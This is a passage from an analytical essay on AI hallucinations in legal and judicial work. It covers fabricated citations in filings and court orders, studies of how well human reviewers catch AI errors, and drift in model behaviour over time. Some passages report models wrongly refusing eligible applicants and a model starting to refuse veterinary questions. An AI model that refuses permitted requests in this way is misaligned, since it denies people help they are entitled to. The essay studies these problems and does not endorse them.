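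In a letter quoted in Above the Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Files Emergency ‘Please Don’t Sanction Us For All These AI Hallucinations’ Letter* (2026), Dietderich admitted that the lawyers had not followed the AI policy and that the citation review had missed both the AI errors and others that seemed to come wholly or partly from manual mistakes. The firm attached a list of about 40 corrections to the motion and related documents. The errors included wrong page and volume numbers and quotations that did not appear in the cited cases.

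The citation review missed manual errors as well as invented citations, so the fluency of AI text cannot fully explain why it failed. A reviewer who opened each case should have noticed a wrong volume number, whether a person or an AI had typed it. Ignoring the AI policy can explain how the invented citations entered the draft, but not why the review missed them.

The motion came soon after the case opened, so time pressure is a plausible cause. But PYMNTS notes that the letter did not identify the AI tool, and outsiders do not know how much of the drafting was automated. The firm could show that its lawyers had completed their training, which is much easier to record than whether someone had read the cases cited in the motion.

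Earlier in 2026, Boies Schiller itself apologised for invented material in a proposed class action against Amazon, Law360 reports. A lawyer at another firm on the same side had used AI, and Boies Schiller had failed to catch the error. Different lawyers may have handled the two cases, so the comparison proves little about the firm. But a lawyer gains from finding an opponent's mistake, and is more likely to trust that someone has already checked a colleague's work.

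### The withdrawn orders in Mississippi and New Jersey

The two federal judges who withdrew AI-assisted rulings in 2025 said their drafts went out before the usual review, whereas Sullivan & Cromwell's citation review missed the errors. Wingate's order of 20 July temporarily blocked Mississippi's ban on diversity programmes in public schools and universities. He replaced it after the state's lawyers complained, but declined to explain the errors at the time, according to MyJoyOnline's *US appeals court considers reassigning case from judge over AI use*.

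Above the Law's *Judges Admit The Obvious, Concede AI Used For Hallucinated Opinions* (2025) reports that both judges first described the errors as clerical. They gave fuller explanations in October, after the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee wrote to them. Wingate called posting the draft "a lapse in human oversight". Neals blamed "human error" for the release of his draft in a securities case, according to The Star's *Two federal judges say use of AI led to errors* (2025).

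Neals had already banned generative AI from legal research and drafting in his chambers, but the intern used ChatGPT anyway and told nobody. According to FedScoop, the ban had been verbal, and Neals has since put it in writing. A written rule is harder to misunderstand, but it does not show which drafts contain AI output. It may also discourage an intern from admitting to using the tool, and a reviewer who believes nobody used AI has less reason to look for invented cases.

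The judges' accounts imply that normal review would have caught the errors. Nobody can test this for the original drafts, but the replacement order in Mississippi offers some evidence. Stieber (2026), in *Appeals Court Allows Mississippi Ban On DEI, Removes Judge Over AI Use*, a report for The Epoch Times, says the replacement order also cited a ruling that does not exist. If so, a fabricated citation survived even after the state had complained about the first order, when Wingate's chambers had good reason to be careful.

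On 22 October 2026, a federal appeals court overturned Wingate's later injunction in the same case and sent the case to a different judge. The court called his original order a "botch job", according to Los Angeles Times' *Federal appeals court clears way for Mississippi schools to enforce DEI ban* (2026). It also found serious faults in the injunction's legal reasoning, so the AI errors do not fully explain its decision. But they contributed to the change of judge, and Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) quotes the court's concern that an objective observer might question the impartiality of the proceedings.

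### Counting the errors that courts caught

Individual cases cannot show how common these failures are. The best-known attempt to count them is a public database run by Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist. It includes decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, usually a fake citation, and some in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed.

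According to Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data, the database contained 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them in the United States. Lawyers were involved in 587 of the US cases, or 39%. Most of the others concerned people representing themselves, who usually have no colleague to check their work. The 587 cases involving lawyers are therefore the relevant ones for studying how review fails inside organisations.

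Vaquill counted 4 US cases involving lawyers in 2023, 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025, and 361 in 2026 by 10 October. The trend may have turned recently. Keckley (2026) reports in Law360 that, according to a legal scholar's research, the number of court cases worldwide involving AI-generated errors fell in both the second and third quarters of 2026. Both can be right, because a very high first quarter followed by a decline could still leave 2026 well above 2025.

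The fall may mean that lawyers are checking more carefully or that the tools have improved. Judges may also have stopped writing about an error that no longer surprises them, and Charlotin leaves out decisions that mention AI only in passing. Recent quarters may look better than they were if contributors to the database find some decisions late. Courts respond weeks or months after a filing, so a fall in decisions does not show when lawyers' work improved.

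The count also depends on how hard people look. Suppose lawyers file 1,000 briefs with fabricated citations in one year, and opponents and judges catch 20% of them, so the database records 200 cases. The next year lawyers file only 500, but courts are more suspicious and catch 50%. The database would show a rise to 250 cases, although the number of bad briefs had halved.

Collections differ on how many cases have been caught. In early June 2026, Charlotin listed 1,058 US cases, while the legal research services Lexis and Westlaw had marked 889 and 797 decisions, respectively, as discussing suspected AI fabrications. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), which reports these figures, notes that they cover only errors that someone caught and a court reported. A firm that quietly corrects a brief may leave no trace, and a letter of advice may never reach an opponent who would check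 its citations.

To calculate an error rate, Charlotin would also need the total number of filings that lawyers prepared with AI, which nobody has. This also makes it difficult to compare firms. Pfefferkorn found that 90% of the firms in her sample were solo practices or had no more than 25 lawyers. This may reflect heavy workloads and little support, but it may also reflect how many US firms are small. It is impossible to say which kind of firm is more careless without knowing how many AI-assisted briefs each kind files.

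### Did people simply break the rules?

One response to these cases is that the rules were fine and people failed to follow them. The R Street Institute, a US think tank, argues that the problem is bad lawyers, not AI, since lawyers exaggerated and cited irrelevant cases long before computers. It considers a special duty to review AI-assisted work redundant because lawyers' professional rules already require accurate citations.

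Sullivan & Cromwell's lawyers ignored the firm's AI policy, Neals's intern broke a ban, and the Louisiana lawyer filed a brief he had not reviewed. Reading the cited cases would have exposed the fabricated citations in each filing, but a new rule requiring people to do so would have added little.

The "bad lawyers" explanation fits less well when a second check also fails. The reviewers of Sullivan & Cromwell's citations may have been careless, but if both the writers and the reviewers were careless, the firm has a problem as well as the individuals. In the two judges' chambers, someone could put a draft on the public docket before it had been reviewed. The R Street Institute attributes the judges' mistakes to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence that should have led to rejecting it. That may describe the clerk and the intern, but by the judges' own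 accounts, the usual reviewers had not yet reviewed the drafts.

If individual misconduct were the main cause, penalties should work. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) takes this view, arguing that sanctions, malpractice claims and damage to reputation leave lawyers worse off for skipping a check than for doing it. The recent fall in cases is consistent with this, but cases had kept rising for years after the first well-publicised fine in 2023, which suggests that the deterrent was weak for many lawyers.

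The size of the penalties may help explain why. Among the US lawyer cases with a recorded amount, the median penalty was $3,000, according to Vaquill. If a lawyer believed that one unchecked brief in a hundred would lead to such a penalty, the expected cost would be $30 per brief, much less than the value of the 96 minutes it took to check the memo in the earlier example. The one-in-a-hundred chance is invented, and a suspension or a lost client could cost far more. But a lawyer under pressure today may give little weight to an unlikely penalty months from now.

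Workload can make a review rule impossible to follow, which is the hardest problem for the explanation that review weakens because reviewers break the rules. If a manager requires a 30-minute check of each draft and sends one reviewer 40 drafts a day, the reviewer can check only 16 in an eight-hour day. Disciplining her for the other 24 would not solve the problem, because a replacement would have the same eight hours. The manager would have to send fewer drafts, hire more reviewers or openly accept a lighter check for some of the work.

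Both judges changed their procedures rather than relying on discipline alone. Neals put his ban in writing and strengthened his review process, and Wingate introduced printed cases and a second reader.

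## Do human reviewers catch the machine's errors?

Many of the errors described so far got through because nobody had checked the output properly. Even a reviewer who reads everything carefully will miss some errors. The share she catches depends on how well she can tell a wrong output from a right one and how readily she objects when she has doubts.

### Ability and willingness to object

Signal detection theory, a statistical method that psychologists use to study decisions under uncertainty, measures a reviewer's sensitivity and threshold separately. Sensitivity is her ability to distinguish wrong outputs from right ones, and the threshold is how strong her doubts must be before she objects. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) criticises evaluations of AI tools for concentrating on accuracy and on how often users agree with the tool, because neither figure shows whether the tool has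 shifted the threshold.

Suppose two reviewers each read 100 drafts, of which 10 contain an error. The first objects to nine of the wrong drafts and 45 of the 90 correct ones. The second objects to five of the wrong drafts and only two of the correct ones. The second reviewer is better at telling wrong drafts from correct ones, with a sensitivity of about 2.0 on the theory's standard scale, compared with 1.3 for the first. But she needs much stronger doubts before she objects, so she misses five errors while the first reviewer misses one.

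An office can therefore raise its detection rate by telling reviewers to object more often, but someone then has to deal with the needless objections. Raising sensitivity is better because it reduces both missed errors and needless objections. It usually requires spending money, for example on more time, easier access to the source documents or a reviewer who knows the area of law.

### Why rare errors are easier to miss

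A sensible reviewer changes her threshold according to how common errors are. If half of all drafts are wrong, an odd phrase is a good reason to stop. If one in a hundred is wrong, the same phrase is probably harmless. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) sets out how the best threshold depends on the frequency of the thing a person is looking for, on her sensitivity, and on the costs and benefits of each outcome. In a simple version, where p is the share of outputs that are wrong, the reviewer should object when the evidence is at least β times as likely to come from a wrong output as from a right one:

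β = ((1 − p) ÷ p) × (cost of a needless objection ÷ cost of a missed error)

The table applies this rule to 1,000 outputs checked by a hypothetical reviewer who has a sensitivity of 2 and considers a missed error 19 times as bad as a needless objection. With that ratio, β is 1 when 5% of outputs are wrong.

| Machine's error rate | Errors | Detection rate | Missed errors | Needless objections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
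| 20% | 200 | 96% | about 8 | about 330 |
| 5% | 50 | 84% | about 8 | about 151 |
| 1% | 10 | 57% | about 4 | about 34 |

When the machine's error rate falls from 20% to 5%, the number of missed errors hardly changes. The reviewer objects less often, so the improvement saves her work but gives the client little extra protection. When the rate falls from 5% to 1%, the machine makes a fifth as many errors, but the number of missed errors falls only by half.

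This reviewer is minimising the total harm from her mistakes, so she is neither lazy nor biased. A real reviewer could do worse, for example if she finds no errors for several months and concludes that there are none. The figures are calculated, and nobody has yet tested them on lawyers reviewing drafts with different error rates.

*Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) explains that a person working with an alarm system should use two thresholds, a lower one after an alarm and a higher one when there is none. This is sensible on average, but errors the software fails to flag then get the least human attention.

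How far a person should defer to an AI depends on which of them is more accurate. According to the calculations in *Beyond AI advice* (2026), people and AI of similar accuracy do best together when the person has no general tendency to accept or reject the AI's advice. A tendency to accept it improves results when the AI is more accurate and can harm them when the person is more accurate. A high rate of agreement with an AI therefore does not prove that its users are biased.

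### When deference becomes automation bias

Deference becomes automation bias when it overrides good evidence that the output is wrong. The clearest sign is that people do worse with the machine's help than without it. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* reports such a result from an easy task in which people classified patterns of dark and light cells. Participants with a biased AI assistant made more errors on the patterns it got wrong than participants working alone did. Almost nobody made mistakes on the other patterns.

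Experts can also leave obvious errors uncorrected. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, ran a preregistered experiment (they recorded their plan in advance) with 1,339 schoolteachers in Greece. The experiment did not involve law, but the task resembled sign-off. Each teacher saw one student's exercise with a proposed mark of 5 out of 10 and gave the mark they thought it deserved. A list stated which of the five answers were correct, so a teacher could work out the fair mark without knowing the subject.

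The researchers randomly told teachers that either a colleague or an AI system had proposed the mark. They also randomly varied whether the proposed mark was too harsh, for work that deserved 8, or too lenient, for work that deserved 2. They then measured how far each teacher's mark was from the fair one.

When the proposed mark was too harsh, teachers' final marks were an average of 1.39 points from the fair mark if they thought the proposal came from a colleague, and 1.59 points away if they thought it came from an AI. The raw difference is 0.2 points, or about 14%. The study's headline figure of 22% comes from a regression estimate of 0.3 points. When the proposed mark was too lenient, its supposed source made no statistically significant difference.

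A teacher who left the harsh mark unchanged would have been three points from the fair one, so an average distance of 1.39 points is large even for the colleague's mark. Much of the failure therefore had nothing to do with AI. The AI label somewhat strengthened an existing tendency to stick with the proposed mark, and only in one direction.

If benefits caseworkers behaved like these teachers, they would leave more wrongful refusals uncorrected when software had proposed them than when a person had, but would correct wrongful approvals about equally well in both cases. This is only an analogy, since each teacher marked one invented exercise in a survey and no student's grade depended on it.

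Goulas and colleagues attribute over half of the effect to teachers' beliefs about the AI's ability and responsibility. But on average the teachers rated the AI less favourably than the human colleague, which makes this explanation less certain than the effect itself. Younger, highly educated teachers who were confident with technology deferred most, though a manager might otherwise choose such people to supervise a new tool.

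### Law students reviewing default judgments

The best evidence from legal work concerns default judgments, which a court can issue when a defendant does not respond to a claim. The Los Angeles County Superior Court receives up to 30,000 requests a year for default judgments in debt collection cases. Its research attorneys spend an average of four minutes on each, checking more than a dozen requirements. Only 6% of defendants respond, so there is rarely an opponent to point out mistakes.

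*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that the researchers built with the court for cases brought by debt buyers, companies that buy unpaid debts and try to collect them. For each legal requirement, the assistant recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied" and links its explanation to quotations or tables in the case file. The researchers made the recommendations easy to verify because earlier studies had found that unsupported explanations could increase reliance on wrong advice.

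The researchers recruited 66 law students, gave them 80 minutes of training designed with a court attorney, and then randomly assigned them to work with or without the assistant. Each student reviewed 12 real cases, judging seven requirements in each, with a limit of 10 minutes per case. Three trained assistants annotated every case, and the researchers treated the majority view as the correct answer.

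Students with the assistant answered correctly 5.3 percentage points more often, a relative gain of 6.0%. They were also 25.9% faster, saving about a minute and a half per case. The largest gains came where students had to search many pages for a particular fact. For example, the assistant reduced errors by 62% on the question of whether the evidence supported the amount of the debt.

Accuracy alone does not show whether the students detected more defects or just objected to fewer sound cases, so the researchers also reported the two rates separately, for 204 case reviews in each group.

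| What the defect should have led to | Defective cases | Defects detected: alone, with assistant | Sound cases accepted: alone, with assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal of the judgment | 11 | 73%, 82% | 82%, 91% |
| A smaller judgment | 18 | 61%, 94% | 93%, 91% |
| An amended claim | 44 | 86%, 89% | 69%, 82% |

For the first and third types of defect, both rates rose, which is consistent with greater sensitivity. A lower threshold would have increased detection but reduced accuracy on sound cases. But the numbers are small. For the most serious defects, the improvement from 73% to 82% reflects only one more detected case, nine instead of eight. The increase for smaller judgments is more substantial, from 11 of 18 to 17 of 18.

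The students caught most of the assistant's mistakes, but they still relied on it too much, because students working alone generally did slightly better on the questions it got wrong. Worledge and colleagues found that this overreliance lowered the students' accuracy less than accepting correct advice raised it.

Students using the assistant were only slightly more accurate than the assistant alone. Averaged over the seven requirements, they were right about 93.7% of the time, compared with 92.7% for the assistant alone and 88.4% for students working alone. Over 204 reviews of seven requirements, that comes to roughly 104 wrong recommendations by the assistant and 90 wrong answers by the students who used it. Since these students caught most of the assistant's mistakes, accepting bad advice can explain at most about 52 of their 90 errors. The other 38 or more must have come from rejecting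 good advice or from running out of time, which could cause errors because the website marked unanswered questions as "satisfied".

The human reviewers caught more than half of the assistant's errors, but they also added errors of their own. They ended up with only about 14 fewer wrong answers than if they had accepted every recommendation, and the difference was not statistically significant. A court that measured only the detection rate would miss the errors its reviewers added.

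Unlike court staff, the students were new to the task, but they had a checklist and up to 10 minutes per case, while the court's attorneys average four. They used the assistant for only a few hours, which was too little time to become complacent or to learn its weaknesses. The team that built the assistant also tested it, and is planning a year-long study with the court.

### Judges using an AI assistant in Pakistan

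A much larger experiment shows what happens in real courts, but it measures the quality of the work less directly. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) randomly assigned 1,559 Pakistani trial judges from 118 district courts to three groups. They gave 1,197 judges access to JudgeGPT and training in how to use it. JudgeGPT is an assistant that searches Pakistani cases and statutes. Another 180 judges received JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law. The remaining 182 took only the general course.

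The targeted training covered legal research, summarising and drafting, with repeated instructions to verify the tool's answers against the sources. Judges who received it logged in about 56 times on average, compared with 10 for those who had the tool and the general course. The training also shifted their use towards improving and summarising text and away from open legal questions, where invented answers are more likely and harder to check. Even so, in about a fifth of all prompts, judges asked the tool to do something close to their own job, such as assessing the right decision or writing the reasoning.

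Districts with more judges in the first group to receive targeted training resolved more cases in 2024. Compared with a district that had no such judges, one with the median share resolved about 1,848 more cases a year, an increase of 6.3%. Appeals per 1,000 resolved cases fell by less than 1%, a decline that is not statistically significant after the strictest corrections. The court records are only at the district level and the analysis covers only targeted training, so it cannot separate the effect of the tool from that of the training.

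The study also covered about 4,000 opinions that judges had submitted through the course. A GPT model compared opinions that the same judge had written before and after the experiment on clarity, facts, reasoning and overall legal quality. It rated the later opinion better in about 59% of comparisons for judges with the tool and targeted training, and 42% for judges without the tool. Two Pakistani lawyers, comparing a sample without knowing which opinion was which, agreed with the model 70.6% of the time and with each other 73.0% of the time.

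This is reasonable evidence that the written opinions did not get worse. But JudgeGPT uses OpenAI's GPT-4 family of models, so one GPT model may have favoured the style of another. A well-organised opinion can also rely on a case that does not support it, and a reader comparing two opinions may not look the case up.

Mehmood and colleagues did not count how many errors JudgeGPT's answers contained or how many the judges caught, so the experiment provides no detection rate. Appeals are an imperfect substitute because a litigant who doesn't notice an error has no reason to appeal over it. The rate at which higher courts reverse the decisions would be a better test, but the researchers expect those results to take several years.

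### What happens when judges overrule a risk score

Older tools provide evidence of the opposite problem, in which people reject advice that might have helped. In some US courts, judges deciding whether to release a defendant before trial see a risk score, which estimates the chance that the defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again. Most of these tools use simple statistical formulas, and they do not write drafts. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews the research on them.

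The strongest study is a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, by Imai, Ben-Michael and colleagues, with a sample of 1,891. Judges made some decisions with a risk score and its recommendation, and others without. They followed the recommendation 70% of the time when they saw it, but their rates of wrongly detaining and wrongly releasing people did not differ significantly from when they did not see it. In a separate comparison, the recommendations alone were less accurate than the judges and unnecessarily harsh, so judges who overruled this tool may often have been right.

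Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied overrides by 62 judges and found that only some made better decisions than the algorithm. The better judges seemed to use relevant information that the algorithm lacked. They were less likely to release defendants when there were aggravating circumstances or a charge of violence against an adult. The weaker judges were more likely to jail defendants with an out-of-state address, although this was a poor predictor of pretrial misconduct. An override can therefore correct an error or introduce one, depending on what the judge noticed.

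Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from this research that the available evidence does not suggest that judges rely too heavily on algorithms. They also cite a Virginia study in which the recommendations' influence declined over time. Their conclusion is persuasive for risk scores, but it may not apply to drafting tools, because a judge can adopt a finished draft without any further work. With a risk score, the judge still has to form a view of the defendant and write the order.

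### How consistent are people without a machine?

Unaided human decisions are an imperfect standard for judging machines. In US asylum and immigration cases, outcomes vary enormously between judges even when courts assign the cases at random. Chance can explain only small differences between large, randomly assigned caseloads, so some people win or lose because of which judge they get.

The same review describes a similar problem in bail decisions. In a study by Kleinberg and colleagues, judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% almost as often as those with a predicted risk of 48%. Stricter judges jailed additional people at every level of risk rather than concentrating on the most dangerous defendants. Some differences between judges reflect values, such as how they weigh the risk of a new crime against the risk of jailing someone who would have behaved. But a difference in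 values alone would not explain why stricter judges jail low-risk people while releasing high-risk ones.

The Los Angeles court's own record is the most useful baseline for its new assistant. In a random sample of 92 default judgment requests, Worledge and colleagues found six that the court should have refused but had granted. In a wider sample of 188 judgments, 4% had defects that should have prevented the judgment, 10% should have been for a smaller amount, and 32% needed an amended claim first. A reviewer who misses some of the assistant's errors could still let through fewer errors than the court did in these samples.

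People also disagree about what counts as an error. The trained assistants who annotated these cases followed detailed guidelines and spent about 14 minutes on each case, but they agreed only 88% of the time on whether a claim was within the time limit. An error that a reviewer seems to have missed may therefore be a reasonable difference of opinion.

### Does human review make a bad system look acceptable?

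Ben Green, a scholar of public policy, argues that people are often unable to do what policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms expect of them. He argues that these policies then legitimise flawed systems, because an agency can answer criticism of its software by pointing to the person who makes the final decision. That person takes the blame instead of the officials who chose the system. Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to provide evidence that the proposed oversight works before they rely on it.

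HMRC's response to the auditors fits this description, since it stressed that staff had made every suspension even though they no longer had the payroll evidence. Research on public attitudes also gives Green some support. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) describes two experiments with 7,651 participants that compared decisions by a human, by an algorithm, and by a human who had seen an algorithm's recommendation. People generally see machine judging as less fair than human judging, but the paper reports that giving a human the final say eliminated this gap in at least some settings. If people trust a decision more because a human had the final say, an agency can gain that trust whether or not the human catches any errors.

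Supporters of human review usually argue that it fails because of poor design, training and incentives, all of which an agency can improve. There is fairly good evidence that better design helps. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2026) found that when participants had to type a corrected value after flagging an AI error, they made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong suggestions. Legal software could have the same effect if it lets a reviewer approve a draft with one click but requires a written explanation to reject it.

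The form of the assistance matters too. Worledge and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with 206 law students in which AI highlighting of legal complaints cut the time needed by 30% with no measured loss of quality. AI summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* reports that tools for examining hypotheses leave users' threshold close to where it would be without AI. Asking reviewers to decide before they see the machine's answer is another way to protect their judgment.

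Training can also help. The Pakistani judges used their assistant differently after targeted training, although nobody measured whether they caught more errors. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* found that a warning made people less likely to adopt an AI's bias in a simulated medical task with non-experts. Sullivan & Cromwell had also warned its lawyers, so a warning is clearly not always enough.

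The evidence for financial incentives is weaker. Beck and colleagues found that a bonus payment made no meaningful difference to performance. Participants' attitudes to AI predicted performance best, and sceptics detected errors more reliably than enthusiasts. The task was not a legal one, and a bonus in an experiment is a weak substitute for the threat of losing a licence or a client. But an office might do better to choose sceptical reviewers than to offer rewards.

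These findings only partly answer Green's first objection, because they show that agencies can improve review but not that any particular agency has. His demand for evidence is reasonable. An agency that defends its software by pointing to a human reviewer should know how many errors that reviewer catches, and it can test this by planting errors among the real outputs.

### Why the detection rate is not fixed

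If an office's tool makes errors in 5% of 1,000 cases and reviewers catch 80% of them, the missed-error formula gives 10 missed errors. If the office buys a better tool with a 2% error rate and reviewers still catch 80%, they miss four. But if the detection rate falls to 50%, they miss 10 again, and if it falls to 40%, they miss 12, which is more than they missed with the less accurate tool.

The detection rate can fall even if the reviewers do nothing differently. Suppose the old tool's 50 errors are 40 fabricated citations and 10 omitted cases, and reviewers catch 95% of the fabrications but only 20% of the omissions. They catch 38 fabrications and two omissions, or 80% of all the errors. The new tool, which is connected to a legal database, fabricates only two citations but still omits 10 cases. The same reviewers now catch about four of its 12 errors, or 33%, and miss about eight.

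A manager who applied the old 80% detection rate to the new tool would expect two or three missed errors, less than a third of the true number. Both of the manager's measurements would be correct, but multiplying them gives the wrong answer because the 80% depended on the mix of errors as well as on the reviewers.

Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, explains the general problem. Let B be a tool's score on a benchmark, which is a standard test, D the condition of its draft, and Z the condition of the document after review. The correct calculation adds up the following over every possible condition of the draft:

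P(Z | B) = Σ P(Z | D, B) × P(D | B)

The first term after the summation sign is the probability of a final result Z, given the draft's condition D and the tool's score. Ordinary studies of reviewers measure P(Z | D), averaged over the tools they used. Using P(Z | D) in place of the first term is safe if, once the draft's condition is known, the tool's score provides no further information about how well review will work. That assumption fails if better tools make more fluent errors that reviewers are more likely to trust.

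Sometimes the two studies measure different errors. Reynolds gives the example of a model that answers 90% of legal questions correctly when it receives the relevant materials, and lawyers who catch 99% of fabricated citations in drafts from a research tool. If the tool fails to find a controlling case in 20% of requests, and the lawyers do not search for missing cases, a fifth of the final memos will still be defective.

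Some vendors advertised commercial legal research tools as free of hallucinations, or invented content, because the tools retrieved material from trusted databases. As Reynolds recounts, Magesh and colleagues later tested tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters and found hallucinations in more than 17% of queries for each. The Thomson Reuters tool also gave incomplete answers to more than 60% of queries. The tools may have improved since then, and the figures don't measure how many errors a lawyer would have caught.

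A firm can measure reviewers' performance directly by scoring the same memos before and after review against a list of relevant authorities prepared without the tool. The score before review gives the tool's error rate, and the difference shows what the reviewers corrected and what they made worse. The firm should separate the results by type of request and error, because an average dominated by easily caught fake citations can hide a problem with omitted authorities. It should also repeat the test when it changes the tool or gives reviewers less time, since either change can alter the detection rate.

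## Why does output quality change over time?

The error rate of a firm's legal research tool may rise or fall after the firm tests it, even if nobody at the firm changes the software. The company behind the model may change it, a court may overturn a leading case, or the firm may take on harder work.

### How accurate are the tools to begin with?

Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI systems, tested three specialist legal products and ChatGPT on 200 US legal research questions in July 2025. Law firms supplied the questions and reference answers. At least two lawyers or law librarians marked each response without knowing where it came from. *VLAIR* (2025) reports accuracy scores of between 78% and 81% for the legal products and 80% for ChatGPT. Lawyers working without generative AI scored lower than every product on accuracy, sources and presentation.

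Evaluators could give partial credit, so a score of 80% does not mean that exactly a fifth of the answers were wrong. The published range may also overstate how well the market performs, since vendors could withdraw before publication. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor took part and then did not want its results made public. Lexis+ AI had also withdrawn from the tasks covered in Vals AI's *Vals Legal AI Report*, published earlier that year.

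Thomson Reuters has its own test, CoCoBench. *When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change* (Alexander, 2026) reports that experienced attorneys reviewed the company's CoCounsel Legal product on 50 tasks that would each take a lawyer about six hours. On nearly 40% of the tasks, they judged the product's answer stronger than the expert-written reference answer. Alexander, who works for Thomson Reuters, gives no error rate, so the remaining answers could have been nearly as good as the reference or seriously wrong.

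Older results were worse. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh et al., 2024) found that Lexis+ AI answered 65% of queries accurately and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research 42%. UNC Law Library reports that hallucination rates in the published version ranged from 17% to 33%. Some of the difference between these figures and the 80% in the Vals study is probably progress, but the products, questions and marking all differed, so it does not measure how much any tool improved. Performance also varies by type of legal work. *PLawBench* (2026) tested ten leading models on 850 questions from Chinese legal practice, and none performed strongly.

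### When the provider changes the model

Many legal tools send their text to a language model that another company runs. That company can retrain the model, compress it to save money, rewrite its hidden instructions or add a filter without changing the name the tool uses to reach it. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, examined the public documentation of nine providers. All nine offered dated or numbered versions, but only two published a central list showing which version each general name pointed to. DeepSeek's general name "deepseek-chat" covered ten documented releases in nineteen months.

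In an early demonstration of the problem, Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and found large changes on several tasks, according to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026). The same paper describes a more recent study by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same name, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

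*Confidently Wrong* (Simpson, Kozak and Doake, 2026) provides the evidence closest to legal work. It tested models on rules with nested exceptions, such as "A is required unless B applies, unless C overrides B". Some questions used a fictional statute on who may crew a spacecraft, and others used a construction insurance policy modelled on real clauses. The researchers asked the same questions in both March and April 2026, using the same prompt and model names.

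| Model and rules | Correct in March | Correct in April |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, spacecraft statute | 61 of 68 (89.7%) | 67 of 68 (98.5%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, spacecraft statute | 62 of 68 (91.2%) | 60 of 68 (88.2%) |
| GPT-5.4, construction insurance | 56 of 58 (96.6%) | 58 of 58 (100%) |

In March, all the errors were wrongful refusals. A benefits agency using such a model could have refused a claimant in March who qualified under an exemption, then approved someone with identical facts in April, with no record of any decision to treat them differently.

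Simpson and colleagues sell a rules engine that competes with language models, so they have an interest in showing that the models are unstable. But two of the three changes made the models look better, and they published their questions and scripts. The cause of the changes is less certain. Simpson and colleagues blame unannounced model updates, but Abraham and Bucknall note that Anthropic documents its Claude 4.6 model names as fixed versions.

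A fixed version of a model can still behave differently if the provider changes the software around it. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) compared one fixed version in June and August. One measure of its bias halved while a related measure stayed the same, and the model began refusing two questions about veterinary matters. The paper concludes that fixing a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, does not fix its behavior. A law firm that insists on a fixed version therefore removes only one cause of drift.

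An average can also conceal much of the change. *RADE* (2026) proposes measuring the share of requests for which two consecutive versions of a system produce different outcomes:

D = P(old outcome ≠ new outcome)

Suppose an agency runs 100 old claims through both versions. The old version decides 90 correctly and the new one 92. If the new version corrected seven old mistakes and made five new ones, 12 decisions changed, so D is 12%. Five claimants are worse off despite the overall improvement, and reviewers who had learned the old version's weaknesses will look for mistakes in the wrong places. D does not show which changes were improvements. It also misses changes in the reasons for a refusal when the claim is still refused.

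### Is the change real or just chance?

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same version can answer the same question differently when asked again. Chen, Zaharia and Zou found that this happened 2.8% and 7.0% of the time. At these rates, about two to five answers would change on a 68-question test, so Claude Sonnet's fall from 62 correct answers to 60 is no evidence that the model got worse.

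Claude Opus, however, changed more than ordinary variation can plausibly explain. In March, Simpson and colleagues took the seven questions it had failed and asked each one ten more times. It got none of the 70 attempts right, though a few should have succeeded if the original failures had been bad luck. A month later, it missed only one question in the whole test.

Without repeated runs, a real change in quality is easy to confuse with random variation. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports that a database function written by one Claude model passed every test on one day and failed a test the next, and suggests that the provider had silently changed its infrastructure. That is possible, but a single failure could also be chance, since "one run is one draw" (Jarmak, 2026, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*). For this reason, Vals AI put each question to each product at least three times.

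Variation between runs affects clients even when a tool's error rate is stable. If the tool gives the wrong limitation period in one run out of twenty, a few clients will get bad advice. An office has to know how much results normally vary before it can recognise drift.

Drift can also improve quality, so an old evaluation can understate or overstate how well a system works now. A firm that rejected Claude Opus for this work in April because of its March results would have turned down a tool that by then answered nearly every question correctly. A firm that still relies on a good score from 2025 may be using a combination of model, search system and instructions that nobody has tested.

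### When the office changes its own system

Staff often change a workflow to fix a problem they have noticed, for example by rewriting the prompt (the standing instruction to the model) or replacing a search tool. Simpson and colleagues showed that a sensible edit can backfire. In the March test, Claude Opus had wrongly refused seven eligible applicants, so they told it to consider each exemption independently. Wrongful refusals fell to four, but the model also approved 20 applicants who did not qualify, a mistake it had not made before. Accuracy fell from 90% to 65%. A manager who checked only the refusals would have thought the edit had worked.

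How a prompt is written can also affect accuracy. In another test, GPT-5.4 had to decide whether contract clauses contained a certain kind of promise not to sue. When the prompt included worked examples, it answered "yes" almost every time and was right on 83 of 154 clauses (53.9%). Without the examples, it was right on 143 (92.9%).

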